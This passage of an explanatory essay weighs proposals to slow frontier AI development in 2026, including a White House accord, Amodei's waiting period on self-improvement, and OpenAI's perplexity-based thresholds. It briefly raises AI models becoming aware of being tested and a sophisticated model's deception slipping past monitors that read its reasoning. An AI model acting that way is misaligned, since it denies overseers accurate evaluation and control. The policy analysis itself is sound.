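Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't tell how senior they are, what tests they saw or how many of their colleagues disagree. Worried employees are also more likely to speak to a reporter than satisfied ones. Still, more than two dozen people is a lot for such a story, and the companies did not dismiss the concern. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, which would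 make their claims easier to assess.

Mills reports that the companies have also discussed keeping their best models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but rivals would find it harder to check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### An accord and a proposed speed limit

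A company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, so several proposals in the autumn of 2026 would have bound the whole industry. The first to win wide agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

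The Accord's terms mostly address mistaken estimates of danger. An auditor might find a weakness that the company's staff had missed, or tell the board about one that managers had played down. It does less about rivalry between companies. The Accord spreads the cost of auditing across the main American companies, but it doesn't limit how fast any of them may develop AI, and an auditor who finds a serious danger has no power to stop the work.

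Amodei wants Congress to go further. His five principles for legislation would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to mandatory testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and block models above certain levels of capability until safety had caught up. The first three requirements could correct a company's mistaken beliefs. The last two would let a company slow down without losing its place to an American competitor.

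For the speed limit, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which Freedom Bunker reports he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would set researchers back 15 days if the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, or 45 days if it would double their speed. People would also have up to three months to study each model before it influenced the next, far longer than Anthropic's own 14 days.

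thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the tests and audits would have any teeth. Large companies already test their models before release, so a law that merely requires tests would change little unless somebody could act on a bad result. He also says that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because an outsider with an employee's access would see trade secrets. If he is right, competition is weakening one of the main checks on mistaken estimates. A company that hides its methods from rivals may also be hiding its errors from the people it invited to find them.

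An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would restrict their access to advanced chips while seeking coordination with China. He believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks it is even larger.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token.

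Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of the scores that OpenAI published. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically assigned the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. OpenAI saw its models develop powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity when log-perplexity fell below 0.8, which corresponds to a typical probability above about 45 per cent. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent.

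He admits that OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them. The company had given its models unsolved math problems for more than a year before an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to produce a series of major results. A developer could therefore have good evidence that one model was harmless and still be wrong about a slightly better one. He also expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. These are reasons to set a limit before anyone has seen a particular danger.

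Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The agreement would address rivalry because all developers would stop at the same point. It would also guard against mistaken estimates of the danger, since a company would have to demonstrate that its monitoring had improved, whatever its managers believed. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, and Pachocki accepts that this helps competitors see where it stands.

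Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for such limits. It measures pretraining, not what later training adds. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they came out almost three years apart and differed greatly in what they could do. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Pachocki would use other measurements alongside perplexity, which should help if companies can agree on them.

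OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry limits on AI but has not set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a company that wanted to continue could declare that it had reached the milestone.

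Altman and Brockman build on the same idea in their essay, where they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They would also limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something they don't understand. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Altman describes this as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

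Altman and Brockman write in their essay that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. Business Standard reports that OpenAI wants common standards partly so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster competitors. The newspaper also notes that nobody has agreed how to measure the gap between a system's intelligence and a person's, or how governments would enforce a limit across borders.

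Limits that AI companies agree on can fail if the companies share a mistake. Suppose they all agree to stay within a limit until a new kind of monitor is ready, but the monitor misses a sophisticated model's deception. They would all exceed the limit, each reassured that the others had accepted the same evidence. A regulator with the power to revisit that decision after a failure would reduce this risk.

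### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office," according to Freedom Bunker. He thinks it would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out everyone else, and he argues that companies that can afford many lawyers could comply more easily than newcomers. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

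The charge deserves to be taken seriously because established companies in many industries have supported regulation that burdened smaller competitors more. Audits and embedded evaluators could have the same effect, since they cost about as much for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Firms in a race can want rules for selfish reasons even when the danger is real.

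But some of Amodei's positions would be odd for a company that mainly wants protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm they cause. Large companies usually prefer a single national law, and most would welcome protection from lawsuits.

The design of a limit also affects who benefits. A fixed ceiling on capability is a poor way to protect an incumbent, because it holds back the leaders and lets other companies catch up. A waiting period that applies equally to everyone keeps the existing gaps roughly as they are. Expensive licences and audits protect large companies the most. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by requiring them only of developers close to the frontier and paying for some of the tests with public money.
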